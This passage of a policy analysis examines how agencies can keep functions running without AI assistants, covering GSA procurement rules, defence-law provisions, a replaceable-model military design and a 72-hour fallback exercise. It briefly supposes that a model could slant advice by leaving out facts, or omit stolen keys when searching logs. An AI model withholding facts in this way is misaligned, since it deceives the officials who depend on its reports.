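Companies objected strongly to the drafts. At a hearing in July, Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar called the notice periods "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service (FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026)). She warned that if the major developers rejected GSA's terms, agencies would have to buy the most advanced AI through other channels. GSA kept the notice requirements. The objection to the notice periods is fair, since online software can change every day, but without notice of changes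 an agency can't know that its fallback matches its usual assistant.

The dispute over open models affects the second fallback. BSA (2026), a software trade association, wanted GSA to drop its restrictions on foreign open-source components. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, said the June draft would pass unworkable duties down to open-weight developers. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is using it. Nvidia's Shane Shaneman proposed making the integrator or operator responsible for handling data instead. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this because it publishes open models, but the operator is the company that holds the data.

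GSA accepted part of the argument. According to FedScoop's account of the final clause, contractors don't have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for fully open models, which publish their architecture, weights, code and data. The exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. This rule favours the models that are easiest to inspect, but may make it harder for civilian agencies to buy services built on some of the strongest open-weight models.

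### Defence law

Defence law has so far dealt more with adopting and assessing AI than with working without it. Basumallik and colleagues describe three relevant sections of the 2026 act:

- Section 1513 requires security standards for AI contractors that address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering.
- Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's models by June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028.
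- Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

None of these, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, requires a command to test a fallback. The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so they could miss a tool that 40 people use in a crisis centre. The framework for assessing models could include a question about how long each user can work without the system, which would be easy to add.

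Other measures are meant to increase the number of suppliers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a framework for approving the security of models and deploying them faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval would shorten one of the main delays in replacing Claude.

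The Senate committee's version would require competition in buying AI and cloud services and give priority to technology from multiple vendors. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA*, it would also require the Pentagon to brief Congress on what it needs to change to move to cloud infrastructure that isn't tied to one vendor. Vincent (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that a separate bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

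### A military system with replaceable models

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose designing the whole system so that no single model is essential. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over what an AI system's output may be used for, which model gets which task, when versions change, what the system refuses to do, what records it keeps, and who approves the final action.

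In their design, the armed forces own a layer of software between the models and the people who act. A request for analysis would go through it as follows:

1. The system labels incoming data with its source and reliability.
2. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return their answers in a common format, so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on the habits of one model.
3. The state's own software checks the answer against the military's rules and decides whether to use it, ask another model or send it to a more senior person.
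4. An authorised person decides whether to act.
5. The system records the model, version, prompt and human decisions, so that staff can investigate a mistake or return to an earlier version.

The design also requires a degraded mode, a planned way to keep working with less capable tools or none when a model is unavailable. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

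This is a sensible way to prevent the problem the Pentagon had in replacing Claude. Wei and Shu would put the state in charge of the connecting layer that Palantir supplies in Maven. The armed forces would then need enough programmers to maintain it, and a fault in it could still cut users off from every model.

Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual, and they report no prototype or test. They work outside the defence institutions they write about and withhold their system's internal methods. Readers can judge the general layout but not whether a working version would be fast or reliable enough. The proposal also protects poorly against slanted advice, because a model can leave out a fact without breaking any rule that the state's software checks.

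### Removing the assistant for 72 hours

An agency can find out whether a function depends on its AI assistant by trying to perform it without the assistant. Suppose a national cyber agency uses one to read incident reports, group those from the same attack and recommend which networks to isolate. It could run the following exercise.

1. Senior officials choose this one function and write down what counts as good enough before anybody starts.
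2. A separate team prepares two similar sets of reports from past incidents whose causes are now known, with some invented ones added so that staff can't simply remember the answers.
3. The staff work through one set with the assistant, which gives a baseline.
4. The agency removes the assistant, any AI features in its other software, and staff access to private accounts on their phones.
5. The staff work through the second set for 72 hours, in normal shifts, while colleagues handle real incidents with their usual tools.
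6. People who don't know which results came from which run score them.

The limits should come from the emergency, not from what the team can usually manage. These are examples:

| What to record | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Completion | At least 95% of reports reach a decision |
| Time | At least 90% of urgent reports reach a decision within two hours |
| Errors | The team misses no more than 5% of the links between related attacks, and isolates no hospital by mistake |

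Running the exercise for three days exposes problems that would not show up in an afternoon. If 60 reports arrive every hour and staff can handle only 45 without the assistant, the backlog grows by 15 an hour. It reaches 60 reports after four hours, or 80 minutes' work, and 1,080 reports after 72 hours, or 24 hours' work. Staff also have to hand over between shifts and work at night, when a missing summary may do more harm.

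If the team stays within the limits, the function doesn't depend on the assistant for that workload, even if the staff disliked working without it. If the team exceeds them, the agency can repeat the exercise with a second provider, a fixed model or its old filtering rules to see which brings the results back within the limits. Another group should do the two runs in the opposite order, because people may improve with practice or get tired.

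One exercise can't establish much about rare errors. A team that makes no mistakes in 50 cases could still have a true error rate of about 6%. The agency would need more cases, or several exercises, before trusting the result for decisions such as cutting off a hospital's network.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues for this kind of testing in a related case, the power to stop an AI system. It calls a stop authority that has never been used or tested "a claim, not a fact". It says institutions should name the person responsible, give a date and a measurable number, and either test the stop under independent observation or admit that they haven't. The same standard would suit a fallback. An agency could publish the date of the test and whether it passed, but show the details only to its auditors, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

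The exercise would take up little of a small team's time. If 20 people each spend three working days a year on it, that is 60 person-days, a little over 1% of their working time. Preparing the reports and scoring the results would take additional time. The Pentagon might be able to use the sandboxes (isolated test environments) that Section 1534 of the 2026 defence act is meant to promote, where staff can practise without affecting live systems.

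### When the attacker is faster

Defenders who give up AI may be too slow against an attacker who uses it. Some of RAND's players worried about this, and the time that AI saved Hugging Face supports their concern. The delay could matter a great deal if an attack spreads by itself. Suppose 10 machines are compromised and the number doubles every hour. A team that contains the attack after three hours has to deal with 80 machines, but a team that takes ten hours has to deal with more than 10,000.

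This is a strong reason to use AI in cyber defence, but not a reason to go without a fallback. An agency can use the best available model every day and still test another, maintain its old rules and practise working by hand. Doing so requires duplicate tools and staff time, and it slows work during exercises. Managers may be tempted to cut spending on the fallback because it looks idle in any year without a crisis.

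Speed also matters less for some functions than for others. A cabinet that takes an hour to decide gains little from getting a briefing five minutes earlier, and police need time to drive to a data centre however quickly an assistant writes their orders. The objection is strongest for detecting an attack and containing it across thousands of machines.

Institutions can prepare for some of that with circuit breakers, the automatic cut-offs that Gruetzemacher proposes. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that if the limit is fixed beforehand, nobody has to decide in a panic. For example, a telecoms operator could disconnect a region when unusual traffic passes a set level. This is fast but crude, because the operator might cut off 10,000 machines to stop an attack on 80. It would also need to have arranged other connections for emergency services.

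The hardest case is a fast, unfamiliar attack when every capable model is suspect. Even well-prepared defenders would probably do worse than they would with a trusted AI. They might still use a suspect model on an isolated machine for tasks whose results people can check. For example, it could search logs for stolen passwords and keys, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. Staff could quickly confirm that the keys it found are real, but they would still have to replace every key on the affected machines because they couldn't easily tell whether the model had left any out.
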